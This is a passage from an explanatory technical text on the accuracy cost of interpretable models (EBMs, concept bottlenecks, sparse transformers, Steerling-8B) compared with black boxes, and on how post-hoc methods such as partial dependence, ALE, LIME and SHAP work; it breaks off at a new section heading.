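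These results show that the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model depends on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. The gap between a neural network and linear regression, for example, will often overstate the loss. The results cannot show how large the loss is, because they include no black boxes.

The most useful figures come from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes both EBMs and strong black boxes. It keeps 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier research, excluding duplicates, artificial data, tasks that nobody would want to solve with tabular methods and data with quality problems. It tests most models with a default configuration and up to 200 random ones, and also combines the predictions of several versions of each model, which usually helps. The table below gives AUCs for seven of the 30 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome.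 The linear model and EBM figures are for tuned and combined versions, and the "best" column gives the highest average score of any single type of model.

| Task | Linear | EBM | Best | Best minus EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (FICO data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 | 0.008 |
| Polish company bankruptcy | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.017 |
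| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.776 | 0.040 |
| Amazon employee access | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.041 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.045 |

On customer churn, the task of predicting which customers will leave, the linear model trails the best model by 0.116. The EBM, which is also interpretable, recovers 0.108 of that, or 93%. Much of the linear model's lost accuracy here therefore comes from its being linear, not from its being interpretable.

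The EBM is within 0.01 of the best model on 20 of the 30 datasets. The gap is between 0.012 and 0.017 on seven others, and 0.04 or more on the remaining three. On one dataset, where the task is to predict whether a customer is a good credit risk, an EBM with default settings has the highest average AUC of any single model.

These gaps slightly overstate what a team would lose. The best model varies by dataset, and we know which it is only from the test scores, so a team choosing in advance would sometimes choose wrongly. On the other hand, averaging the probabilities of several EBMs produces a model that is no longer exactly a sum of curves. This matters little in practice, because a single set of default settings does almost as well (0.922 on churn and 0.839 on Amazon access).

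Benchmarks also leave out any accuracy that people gain by reading a model and then fixing the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) objects that most comparisons use fixed datasets that nobody cleans in response to a model's results. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no further work on the features and that such work could change the rankings.

### Where the gap is large

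The Amazon task is to predict whether an employee will get access to a computer resource. All the features are categories, such as the employee's manager or department, and some have very many possible values. The best model is CatBoost, a form of boosting designed for data like these. The EBM scores 0.041 lower. XGBoost and LightGBM, which are also black boxes, trail CatBoost by about half as much, at 0.862 and 0.858. So about half of the EBM's shortfall probably has more to do with how a program handles categories than with whether people can read the model. CatBoost converts a category into a number based on the past outcomes of cases in that category. An analyst could prepare similar features for an EBM, which might close part of the gap. The linear model also beats the EBM here, so the EBM's ability to fit curves gave it no advantage on this task.

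Another cause is that an EBM leaves out interactions among three or more features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that GAMs lose accuracy on datasets where such interactions dominate, but are competitive with neural networks on tabular data overall. The coupon task looks like an example, since whether a driver accepts a coupon may depend on the combination of coupon type, time of day, destination and passengers.

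The largest losses in TabArena are in regression. On a dataset of the noise that aerofoils make in a wind tunnel, the typical error is 4.74 for the linear model, 1.94 for the EBM and 1.07 for the best black box, an early version of TabPFN. On a dataset about protein structure, the EBM's error is 45% higher than the best model's. In both cases the features probably come much closer to determining the answer than a credit history does, and theory suggests that simple models do worst on such problems. EBMs can still do well on other regression problems, and an EBM has the lowest average error of any single type of model in predicting medical insurance costs.

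### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, the best black boxes for tabular data were tuned boosted trees and neural networks, which learn each dataset from scratch. Developers of tabular foundation models instead train a large neural network once, on a huge number of artificial datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which a program creates a random network of causes and effects, generates rows of data from it, hides some of the variables and picks one of the others as the target. The program discards any dataset in which the target is impossible to predict. The neural network learns to fill in missing targets in the remaining datasets.

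To make a prediction on real data, the user gives the network the entire training table along with the new case. The network answers in one pass, without changing its parameters. Tracing a prediction by hand would therefore mean following every training row through the network. The network in TabPFN-3.5, a model the company Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters.

These models have improved quickly. The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a version for 50,000 rows that, without tuning, outperformed tuned boosted trees on TabArena. TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows.

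TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between two methods, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger one should win ten matches for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Cheng and colleagues give the full leaderboard of 99 entries as it stood in October 2026, from which these are the most relevant:

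| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned and combined | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM ranks above the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction. But it is about 700 points behind the leader, so the leader should beat it on 98% of datasets.

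Elo counts a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.04. Improvability measures the size of the difference. It is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. In the 2025 figures for churn, the EBM's error is 0.076 and the best model's is 0.068, so the EBM's improvability is about 11%. The measure is sensitive to small differences when every model is nearly perfect. On a dataset about airline passengers' satisfaction, the EBM's AUC is 0.986 and the best is 0.995, so its improvability is about 64%, compared with 1% on the FICO data.

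The EBM's average improvability was 14.4% in the 2025 table and is now 20.6%. Some of the increase may come from the larger number of entries, since the best of 99 results tends to beat the best of a smaller number by luck. Most of it probably comes from the foundation models. CatBoost's figure rose more, from 7.6% to 16.7%. Foundation models have therefore moved ahead of the older black boxes as well as the interpretable models, and the EBM is closer to CatBoost than it was.

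It is less clear how well this lead holds up outside TabArena, which covers only data where a random split into training and test cases makes sense. A hospital may need predictions for patients from a new region or for next year's patients. The benchmark BeyondArena includes such tests. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place there overall, but tuned neural networks that learn each dataset from scratch still did best on large datasets and when the test cases came from new groups or later dates. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on new groups and later dates. BeyondArena's classification leaderboard has no EBMs or sparse trees among its 41 methods, so it doesn't show whether interpretable models lose more or less accuracy than usual under these conditions.

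### Making part of a model readable

A team can recover some of the lost accuracy without giving up readable models, for example by using one of the partially interpretable trees described earlier. Suppose that such a tree decides 700 out of 1,000 loan applications and passes the 300 hardest to a black box. On the 700, the tree makes 56 mistakes, compared with 54 if the black box had decided them. On the 300, the black box makes 90 mistakes, compared with 108 if the tree had decided them. Over all 1,000 applications, the tree alone would make 164 mistakes, the black box alone 144, and the combination 146.

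The combination avoids 18 of the tree's 20 extra mistakes, and anyone can follow 70% of its decisions. But the opaque decisions go to the applicants whose cases are hardest to judge, and 30% of those decisions are wrong. These applicants have more reason than the others to challenge the result, but less information to use in a challenge.

Another approach uses a neural network for most of the calculation but makes the last step visible. ModernNCA, which had the highest AUC on customer churn, turns each customer into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for past customers. Its prediction is an average of what those customers did, with more weight on the most similar ones. If three past customers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third left, the predicted chance of leaving is 0.7. An analyst can look up all three and judge whether they are sensible comparisons.

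Foundation models may do something similar. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which examined the inner workings of several of these models and found that they make their final predictions through simple similarity comparisons. If so, developers could show users which training cases most influenced a prediction. Users would still not know why the network treats those cases as similar, and most of what it has learned lies in how it measures similarity.

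A foundation model can also help train a smaller model that then replaces it. Prior Labs offers a program that converts TabPFN-2.5's behaviour on one dataset into a small neural network or a collection of trees, and suggests it for organisations whose interpretability or regulatory requirements limit the kinds of model they can use. The result is faster and more familiar, but a large collection of trees is no easier to follow than a random forest. Prior Labs says the program could support other types of model. An EBM or a single small tree would be more useful to anyone who wants to read the model, but would probably lose more of TabPFN-2.5's accuracy.

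### When a gap of 0.01 matters

An AUC gap of 0.01 means that the better model puts one more pair in the right order out of every 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a disease, and can tolerate false alarms for 10% of the healthy ones. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.80 finds 232 of the sick patients and a model with an AUC of 0.81 finds 242, with 950 false alarms in each case.

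Finding ten more patients matters a great deal if the disease is deadly and treatable. A firm using a model to decide who receives an advertisement might never notice a difference that small. In a national screening programme, the difference would be much larger than ten. AUC averages over every possible threshold, so two models with the same AUC can find different numbers of patients at the threshold the hospital uses. A team that knows its threshold should compare the models there.

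The hospital may also struggle to tell whether a gap of 0.01 is real. The standard error of an AUC of 0.80 is about 0.012 when 500 of 10,000 patients are sick, and about 0.038 when 50 of 1,000 are. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because patients who are hard for one model to classify tend to be hard for the other, but a small hospital still could not reliably detect a gap of 0.01.

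Other choices can matter more than the choice between an EBM and a black box. On the Amazon data, tuning raised XGBoost's AUC from 0.834 to 0.859. A carelessly tuned black box can therefore do worse than a well-built interpretable model, even on a task where the best black box is clearly better. In the pneumonia case, the error that mattered most would not have shown up in the AUC.

### When an additive model stops being interpretable

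A GAM can be hard to understand if it has many features. Lipton made the same point about linear models with a thousand features, and one of TabArena's datasets has more than 1,700. Terms that combine two features make a GAM harder to understand, since even 20 features form 190 pairs.

Correlated features cause a different difficulty, which can arise in a model with only two curves. Suppose a model includes both weight and waist size, which nearly always rise together. For a heavy patient, scores of +0.5 for weight and +0.5 for waist size give the same total as +2.0 and −1.0. The two versions make almost the same predictions, but a doctor who read the second would conclude that a large waist protects people. More generally, if two features always move together, we can add any function g to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing the sum:

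(f₁ + g) + (f₂ − g) = f₁ + f₂

When features are strongly correlated, the data cannot determine their individual curves, so the curves' shapes depend on details of the training method. An EBM visits the features in turn and takes small steps, so it tends to split an effect between them. A method that looks for a sparse model tends to give the whole effect to one feature and drop the other.

Rudin and colleagues scrambled the features of the FICO models one at a time, as Breiman had done with his forest. Scrambling the share of available revolving credit that a person had used raised the loss of logistic regression by 23%, but made no difference to the two-layer additive model, which relied more on the number of recent credit inquiries. The two models have almost the same AUC and both are readable, yet they give a lender opposite impressions of whether credit use matters. Each impression is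 accurate about how one model works, but doesn't establish why people default.

A team can check for this problem by refitting the model on random samples of the training data. If the curves for weight and waist size change a lot between refits while the predictions stay the same, the doctor should interpret only their sum, as the combined effect of body size. Dropping one of the two, say waist size, makes the model shorter and the remaining curve steadier, but the weight curve then includes whatever waist size contributed. A doctor could use that curve to predict a patient's risk, but not to tell the patient how much losing weight would reduce the risk.

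## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on images and language?

Unlike a table column such as age, a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show part of a wing in one photograph and sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes most pixel values without changing what the picture shows. A GAM with one curve per pixel would therefore be easy to write down, but its curves would not help anyone understand its predictions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) adds that explanations based on single pixels are vulnerable to variations too small to see.

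Language models have a similar problem because their inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token "bank" means different things next to "river" and "loan", and a fragment such as "ing" means almost nothing alone.

An interpretable model of images or text therefore has to turn pixels or tokens into units that people recognise, such as a curved beak or a topic of conversation. In most designs a neural network does this step, which nobody can follow by hand, so only the rest of the calculation is readable.

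### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes a prediction in two steps:

1. A neural network gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list.
2. A second model, often just a weighted sum, predicts the label from those scores alone.

Suppose a model distinguishes two species of bird by calculating 4 × "curved beak" − 3 × "red wing", and predicts the first species if the result is positive. A photograph with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0. If a birdwatcher sees that the beak is straight, she can set the "curved beak" score to 0. The total falls to −0.6, and the model predicts the second species. One of the design's main attractions is that people can correct a concept and get a better prediction.

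The first step needs training images with concept labels. The standard collection is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and most researchers use 112 of its concepts. Newer methods avoid the cost of labelling concepts by hand. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a vision-language model, which has learned to match images with text, scores how well each concept fits each image.

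The concept list limits accuracy, as *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains. Two images with identical concept scores must get the same label. If two equally common species always have the same scores, no second step can be right about more than half of those birds. Some models add a side channel, which passes extra information from the image to the second step. This can restore accuracy, but the concept scores no longer show everything the prediction depends on.

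### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored examples, so it doesn't need named concepts. The best-known version is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It converts each region of a new image into a list of numbers and compares that list with those for its prototypes, which are patches from training images. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching region. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities.

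If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored sparrow's head, its wing has a similarity of 0.3 to a stored sparrow's wing, and the weights are 5 and 2, the evidence for "sparrow" is (5 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.3) = 5.1. The user can look at both pairs of patches. On CUB, Chen and colleagues reported that their models were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they had adapted.

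The user still has to guess whether two patches match because of their colour, shape or texture. The match may also depend on evidence outside the highlighted patch, because in a deep network the numbers for one region can depend on most of the picture. A "head" match may therefore partly reflect the wings or the background.

### Accuracy gaps on image benchmarks

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares concept bottlenecks with linear probes. A linear probe predicts an image's label from a weighted sum of features produced by a pretrained image network (the encoder). Those features have no names, so the probe is a black box. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet100, which has 100 kinds of object, and Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene.

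| Images | Encoder | Source of concept scores | Linear probe | Concept bottleneck | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 90.1% | 1.2 |
| ImageNet100 | DINOv2 | CLIP | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |

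On ImageNet100, replacing SAIL with SigLIP, another vision-language model, removes most of the gap. The choice of encoder matters more, since a bottleneck on the best encoder beats a linear probe on ResNet-50 by almost five points. Tapli and colleagues trained their bottlenecks to match the linear probe's probabilities as well as the correct labels, which added 3.2 points on ImageNet100 and 1.8 on Places365 for the versions using SAIL. But on Places365 the bottleneck still lost a quarter of the probe's accuracy. A network retrained end to end might beat the linear probe, in which case the true loss of accuracy is larger than these gaps.

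A concept bottleneck can lose very little accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects a small set of concepts without human labels. The method matched its black-box teacher on most of six image datasets, came within two points on two others, Dogs-10 and ISIC-7, and did better than the teacher on Flowers-102.

### Concept leakage

These accuracy figures are reassuring only if the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose a model scores "curved beak" at 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A person would read both scores as "the beak is curved", but the second step can use the small difference to tell the species apart.

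Tapli and colleagues found an extreme case. In many recent models, both steps are linear. If f(x) stands for the encoder's features, W₁ for the weights that produce the concept scores and W₂ for the weights that produce the label, the prediction is

W₂ × (W₁ × f(x)) = (W₂W₁) × f(x)

The two sets of weights multiply into one, so with enough concepts the model can do whatever a linear probe does, regardless of what the concepts are called. Models of this kind scored over 85% on ImageNet100 both with terms from Roman law as the "concepts" and with random strings of letters.

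Tapli and colleagues therefore put a non-linear layer in the first step. With nonsense concepts, accuracy then fell by roughly 25 points, which shows that the concept names now matter. But accuracy was still around 60%, on a task where guessing gets 1%. A likely reason is that a vision-language model's score for a random string still measures the picture, and a few thousand arbitrary measurements can identify an object quite well.

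In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the accuracy on CUB the concepts could explain. They gave classifiers only the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas published concept bottlenecks often exceed 70%.

Part of the explanation is how researchers label the training data. They usually take a majority vote for each species and give every photograph of that species the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the bird's legs. These labels agree with the annotations for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, or 84% where the annotator was certain. Yet concept bottlenecks match the species-level labels about 95% of the time, probably by recognising the species and filling in its typical features.

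Saralajew and colleagues then restricted how much of the picture each concept score could depend on, and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| What each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
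| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the drop from 72% to 43% probably comes from removing clues that have little to do with the named concept. Even with small patches, the model did not always use the right part of the image. When it was trained on species-level labels, its scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time, often because it used the head, which is a good indicator of species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised this to 46%.

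Leakage undermines the birdwatcher's correction. If "curved beak" is really a score for species, setting it to 0 removes evidence about the whole bird, and the new prediction no longer reflects what she saw. Concept embedding models have a different problem, a side channel. They attach a list of unnamed numbers to each concept, and the second step uses those lists. In the audit, one such model was 76.9% accurate, while a classifier given only its concept scores was 69.7% accurate. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept described, the concept's score fell by only 0.03 on average, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

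Concept models without leakage could score higher than 37.5%. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph and sometimes made mistakes, and yes-or-no labels leave out degrees of colour or curvature that a network can detect. Small patches also make it harder to recognise shapes and patterns. Some leakage may even be useful when the concept list is incomplete. But until someone has checked for leakage, a gap of one or two points between a concept bottleneck and a black box cannot be taken as the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable.

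### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make an entire language model easier to understand, including the part that forms the concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Python code. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every neuron has thousands of connections. Each connection has a strength called a weight, and a weight of zero means there is effectively no connection.

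After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They removed components by fixing each at its average value, and required the remaining circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability on the right answer. They then counted the nonzero weights in each circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks.

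Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and another component copies that information to the end of the string. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

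Understanding a circuit also let the team predict a mistake. One model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a given total size, sparser models were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and prediction, but the team struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

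A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several components that also did other work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), however, tested surviving weights individually and found that a substantial fraction could be explained, far more than in dense models.

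### Routing a language model through named concepts

The alternative is to leave most of the transformer dense and put a concept bottleneck near its output. This is harder for language than for bird images, because the next word can depend on almost anything. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bottleneck may discard information that the predefined concepts do not cover.

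The company Guide Labs built a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. They first used language models to build a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and to label the training text with them. Just before the output, Steerling splits its internal state into three parts:

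state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and there are about three times as many of them as named ones. The residual is whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't capture. The score for each possible output word is the exact sum of the contributions from these three parts, so a user can see which concepts raised or lowered it. The transformer that detects the concepts remains opaque.

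Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that the module worsens performance by a small amount that does not change with scale. In one of their two types of model, ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 15% with the module and 13% without it. The larger reduction with the module probably overstates the benefit of scale, because the module harms the smallest models most. Its library has a fixed size, so the module takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling.

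At full size, Steerling was compared with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the six-point difference does not measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

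Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contribute 2 units to a word's score, unnamed concepts 5 and the residual 1, the concept share is 7/8, or 87.5%, although named concepts contribute only a quarter of the total. Removing the residual would have raised the reported share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this in smaller models and decided against it because the loss of capability was too large.

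Leakage is a risk here too. Early in training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels, partly to keep other information out of the scores. It phased this out by the end of training, so the finished model depends on its own scores. There is some evidence that the concept names are meaningful. Another language model rated how well each concept's most strongly associated words fitted its name, and the ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5.

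Steering, the equivalent of the birdwatcher's correction, works less reliably. Madsen and colleagues strengthened a concept inside the model and checked whether the text moved towards that topic while remaining fluent. At first, about a third of the concepts tested never activated, however much they were strengthened. Extra training raised the combined score for topic and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

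### An inherent cost or too little engineering?

One reading of these results is that the penalty is inherent. Images and language are closer to deterministic problems than credit or recidivism, so there is less reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one. A fixed list of concepts leaves things out, which would explain the gap on Places365 and Guide Labs' decision to keep the residual. For weight-sparse models, part of the penalty is physical, because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not catch up, because it would need extra space for wiring to route each weight.

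The gap may instead exist because researchers have spent years improving black boxes and much less time on interpretable alternatives. Better components reduced the gap on ImageNet100 from 5.8 points to 0.4. Gao and colleagues list several inefficiencies they expect can be fixed, such as neurons that stop working during training. Some of Steerling's weaknesses also had little to do with interpretability. Its first training run hid too much of the text and included too little mathematics and code. After Guide Labs corrected this, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose 17 points.

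The engineering explanation is more convincing when only the last step has to be readable, since several image models already achieve this with almost no loss of accuracy. It is weaker when the prediction must depend entirely on named concepts and each concept must represent only what its name describes. No model here does this without a large loss of accuracy, although nobody has proved that the loss is unavoidable. Labelling many more concepts in individual bird photographs would help show whether models without leakage can approach the accuracy of a black box or will remain well below it.

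## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

When no interpretable model is accurate enough, or a black-box model is already in use, people can try to explain the black box's predictions after training. Most methods change the input, record how the prediction changes, and summarise the results. They differ in what they change and how they summarise it, so two methods can give different answers about the same model even when neither contains an error. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour over a whole dataset, from local methods, which explain a single prediction.

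### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot is a global method. It shows how the average prediction changes when we give everyone the same value of one feature and then vary that value. To find the height of the curve at a weight of 120 kg, an analyst sets every patient's weight to 120 kg, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other weights gives the whole curve:

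PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of patient i)

Here f is the model, v is the weight and n is the number of patients. The analyst chooses the feature, the values to plot and the dataset to average over.

Setting everyone's weight to 120 kg creates some hypothetical patients who are that heavy but have very small waists, and the training data contain no one like them. The model's predictions for these patients may be badly wrong, yet those predictions count as much as any others in the average. The analyst could instead average the predictions for patients who actually weigh about 120 kg. But those patients also tend to have large waists, so the curve for weight would include the effect of waist size.

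Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. An ALE plot shows how predictions change as a feature moves a short distance, for people who already have roughly that value:

1. Divide the range of weights into intervals that contain equal numbers of patients.
2. For each patient, make one prediction with the weight at the top of their interval and one with it at the bottom, and take the difference.
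3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the weight of interest, and shift the finished curve so that its mean is zero.

As a formula, where the sum runs over the intervals up to v:

ALE(v) = Σ average of [f(top, other features) − f(bottom, other features)] − constant

Suppose the model predicts x₁ + x₂². In step 2, x₂² is the same in both predictions and cancels out, so the curve for x₁ is correctly a straight line, however strongly the features are correlated. Apley generated 200 cases from this rule, with x₁ and x₂ nearly equal, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, but the partial dependence curves were not. He then added noise and trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate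 to be useful.

ALE also needs fewer predictions than a partial dependence plot. It needs two per patient, whereas a partial dependence plot needs one per patient for every value plotted, or 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points. The analyst has to choose the number of intervals. Using fewer makes each interval wider, which moves patients further from their real weights, while using more leaves fewer patients in each interval to average over.

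Averaging can hide interactions. If a model predicts x₁ × x₂, and x₂ is zero on average, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, even though x₁ affects nearly every prediction. Analysts can check for this by drawing a separate line for each person, or by plotting two features together.

### LIME

LIME is a local method that finds the simple model, usually a linear one, that best imitates a black box near a particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how to apply it to a text classifier:

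1. List the words in the text.
2. Delete words at random to make many altered versions, and run the black box on each one.
3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, such as exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Select up to K words, and fit a linear model to the black box's scores.

The linear model g minimises the weighted squared error

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered texts z. Each word's coefficient then shows how much its presence raises or lowers the score.

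Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was relying on a coincidence in the dataset, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

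The user chooses K, the width σ, the number of samples and the units to delete. If the units are patches of an image, an explanation cannot show that a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia. The width determines what counts as near. For example, a lender's model might predict a 10% risk of default for debts of up to 40% of income, and one percentage point more for each point above that. An applicant's debts are 38% of her income. A line fitted to the predictions at 37%, 38% and 39% has a slope of zero, so debt appears not to matter. A line fitted at 28%, 38% and 48% has a slope of 0.4. Both lines describe the model correctly over the range they cover.

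Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that a slope is also different from a contribution. A contribution is the slope multiplied by the applicant's distance from some reference value. If the reference is the average applicant, whose debts are 28% of income, a slope of 0.4 gives her a contribution of 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points. Since the samples are random, a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

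### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between a prediction and a starting score among the features. A feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which we could add the features.

Imagine that a bank scores card payments for fraud. A payment that is neither foreign nor at a casino scores 10. A foreign payment scores 30, a casino payment scores 20, and a payment at a foreign casino scores 80. To explain the score of 80, we start at 10 and add the two features in each possible order:

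| Order | Foreign adds | Casino adds |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign, then casino | 30 − 10 = 20 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Casino, then foreign | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 30 |

The values sum to 70, the difference between 80 and 10. For any number of features d, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always 1/2.

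The Shapley values of 40 and 30 do not show that the two features interact. A foreign location alone adds 20 points and a casino alone adds 10. When both are present, the score rises by another 40 points, and the Shapley values give half of these to each feature. A model in which a foreign location always adds 40 and a casino always adds 30 would have the same Shapley values, but it would score a foreign payment outside a casino at 50, whereas the real model scores it at 30. In the real model, changing the location to foreign adds 20 points without a casino and 60 with one, but never the 40 given by its Shapley value.

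Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They argued that only Shapley values have three desirable properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the argument, because always adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three. In the fraud example, adding the location first would give 20 and 50. To rule this out, we must also require that features with identical roles get equal values.

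Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Programs therefore sample the sets or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

Kernel SHAP, which works for any model, fits a weighted linear regression as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. With four features, a set of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and a set of two gets 0.125. LIME's weights fall with distance from the original input, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

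### What it means for a feature to be absent

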